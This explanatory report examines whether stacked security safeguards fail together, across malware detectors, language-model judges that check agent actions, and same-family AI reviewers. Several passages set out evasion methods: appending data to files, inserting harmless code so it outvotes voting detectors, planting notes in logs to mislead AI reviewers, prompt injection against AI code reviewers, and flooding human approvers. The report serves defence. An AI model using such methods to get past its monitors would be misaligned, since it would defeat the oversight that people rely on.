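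The 5% also no longer holds once an attacker discovers the shared weakness, because the attacker can then make all three safeguards fail every time.

An owner can test for correlated failure by running all the safeguards on the same attacks and counting the attacks that all of them miss. With 200 attacks, the owner would expect ten such misses in the second case and probably none in the first. The test reveals only weaknesses that those 200 attacks exploit.

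Extra safeguards can also raise more false alarms. If three detectors each independently flag 0.1% of harmless events, and an alarm from any one of them counts, together they flag about 0.3%. A million harmless events would then produce about 3,000 false alerts, instead of the 1,000 from a single detector.

### When malware detectors fail together

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop et al., 2011) describes an analysis of 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. The researchers submitted the samples to 32 antivirus products and found that using more than one product could significantly improve detection. That result does not show how well a combination of products resists malware altered to evade it.

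In the *MAB-Malware* tests of 2020, malware altered to fool one research detector usually fooled the other but rarely fooled commercial products. Although one research detector used decision trees and about 2,350 measured features, and the other was a neural network that read raw bytes, adding data to the end of a file worked well against both. The commercial products seemed to rely on different clues, such as the names of a file's sections.

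Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, found that evasion transferred much less between detectors of the same two general kinds. Malware altered to evade the neural network cut its detection rate from 80% to 38%, but cut the tree-based detector's rate only from 77% to 74%. The attacks probably explain much of the difference between the studies. The 2024 attacks moved existing code around within a tight size limit, while the earlier study's relied on added data. Two detectors can therefore share a weakness to one kind of change and not to another.

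Newer results fall between these extremes. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, computed evasive changes on a neural network and tested them on a tree-based detector. A simple attack succeeded 52.9% of the time. A more refined one succeeded 45.2% of the time, apparently because it fitted the neural network too closely. *Phantomware* (2026) reports that attacks transfer more easily when detectors have similar training data as well as similar designs, so a company that buys two products trained on the same files may get less protection than it expects.

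Attackers can also prepare for diverse model designs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that attacks transferred notably less often between different designs. Attackers improved their chances, without guaranteeing success, by searching for changes that fooled several different stand-in models at once.

Detection also depends on how the owner combines the detectors' verdicts. Salman and colleagues added a third detector, which compared files with stored fingerprints, and let the three vote. The majority vote caught 94% of unaltered malware, 76% after an attack on the neural network, and only 54% after an attack on the fingerprint detector. Treating a file as malware if any one detector flagged it caught at least 98% of malware in every case, but also flagged 40% of unaltered harmless files, mainly because one detector did badly on that test set. The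 fingerprint detector's own results are inflated because its database already contained the original version of every file.

Some malware detectors cut a file into pieces and take a majority vote among them, but this does not provide defence in depth. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) scored 30 Windows malware detectors from 0 to 1 on their resistance to evasion. One neural network scored 0.79 without voting, while versions of it that used voting scored between 0.45 and 0.58. The researchers suggest that attackers can insert enough harmless code for the harmless pieces to outvote the rest. The original network also had an unusual advantage because it read only the first 100 kilobytes of a file and so missed much of the inserted code.

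All these detectors examine files without running them. Behavioural detection, which monitors programs as they run, was a useful second safeguard in a small test. *MAB-Malware* took 30 altered ransomware programs that had evaded file-examining detectors and ran them on computers protected by three commercial products. Two products blocked them. The third detected all 30 when it could reach the vendor's cloud, but let them all encrypt files when it was offline.

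### When language models fail together

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would have given 33%. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

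Voting doesn't remove errors that most models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

These studies do not directly measure how often two security systems miss the same attack. Kim's 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. If detectors must choose between "malicious" and "harmless", two that are both wrong always give the same answer. Defence in depth depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

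*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which the safeguards should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
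|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two language models missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. Mixing vendors made little difference. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, had about as many errors in common with the other models as models from a single company had with one another.

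Yang also added rules about cloud systems to the fixed rule set. They cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed, so testing the rules alone would have made the addition look worthwhile.

The result for rules is encouraging but limited. Yang found no sign that the rules and the language models failed together, though the data were too sparse to establish independence. Nobody tried to write actions that would get past both. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in one part of the test, which dealt with cloud accounts and other subjects they did not cover. On another research team's collection of risky scripts, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rules and the models failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

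### When one model family acts and checks

If one language model investigates alerts and a second from the same family reviews its verdicts, both can fail together for two reasons. They learned similar things, so both may misclassify an unfamiliar attack as routine. They also read the same material, so a note planted in a log may mislead both. Using a reviewer from a different vendor could help with the first problem, though Yang's results suggest not by much, and that reviewer would still read the planted note.

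An AI reviewer may also overrate models similar to itself. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Self-review can still be useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of vulnerable code that they had written themselves. They recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19 (21.3%). This result means little without a false-positive rate, because a reviewer that flagged all code would catch all 89. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned triage system is stronger evidence, because it used a single underlying model in separate roles and still missed far fewer attacks than the ordinary designs.

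Using the same model in a second role is a reasonable way to catch careless mistakes, but owners should not count it as a second safeguard against someone who writes text to fool that model.

### Each new safeguard is another target

An AI safeguard has to read untrusted material, and it may need passwords and permissions of its own. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human code reviewers with several AI agents, ideally based on different models, that must all agree. Yet it acknowledges that attackers can target these agents with prompt injection, which they could not do with human reviewers.

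In the earlier example, adding a fourth safeguard with the shared weakness reduced the share of missed attacks by about 0.01 percentage points. If every safeguard had wide permissions and an attacker had a 2% chance of taking over each one, adding the fourth would raise the chance of at least one takeover from 5.9% to 7.8%. If a takeover were as damaging as a missed attack, the fourth safeguard would do more harm than good. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In Pandey and Bhujang's log study, restricting the model's answers made another defence less effective at preventing false labels.

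This objection is strong against adding more AI with more privileges, but weaker against a checker that can only block an action or send it to a person. An attacker who controls such a checker can make it approve everything, which leaves only the other safeguards, or block everything, which disrupts work. The attacker gains no new power to change settings or read customer records.

Defenders can also add safeguards that work differently from the AI they protect, such as fixed rules, isolation, behavioural detection and human review. A note planted in a log to mislead the AI cannot change how a fixed rule or a sandbox works, although each of these safeguards has its own gaps.

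Huang prefers limits built into a system's structure to checks that must recognise each attack. In one of his examples, an agent receives a digital permit to read customer record 12345 for 60 seconds. If an injection then causes the agent to request another record, the database rejects the request because the permit does not cover it. But this safeguard still depends partly on AI, because in Huang's design a model helps translate the user's request into the scope of the agent's permits. An attacker who manipulates that model could obtain a permit that is too broad.

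Human review can also inherit a weakness from the agent if the analyst reads only the agent's summary. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* includes overwhelming human reviewers with requests and hiding an attack in a flood of ordinary-looking log entries. Huang suggests grouping low-risk approvals together and showing high-risk ones separately with clear context. This lets reviewers give more attention to dangerous requests, provided attackers can't manipulate the system that sorts requests by risk in the same way.

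### Matching safeguards to the seven threats

The table pairs each of Huang's threats with a safeguard that does not depend on the part that has failed.

| Threat | Safeguard that does not share the weakness | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Fixed rules that nobody derived from the suspect data | Attacks that the rules do not describe |
| Evasion | Behavioural detection for disguised files; fixed escalation rules for text that misleads a language model | Harm before detection, and attacks outside the rules |
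| Compromise | Permission limits that ordinary software enforces outside the agent | Misuse of the actions that the agent may still take |
| Non-compliance | Fixed limits on what data the system collects and keeps, with legal review before launch | Judgements about what is proportionate, and later changes in use |
| Bias | Tests on each group, with labels from experts who do not see the system's verdicts | Groups with too few cases, and prejudices that the experts share |
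| Lack of explainability | Complete records that ordinary software writes as the system works | The records show what the system read and did, but not always why |
| Model extraction | Isolation and permission limits that still hold when an attacker knows the model | Attacks that succeed within those limits |
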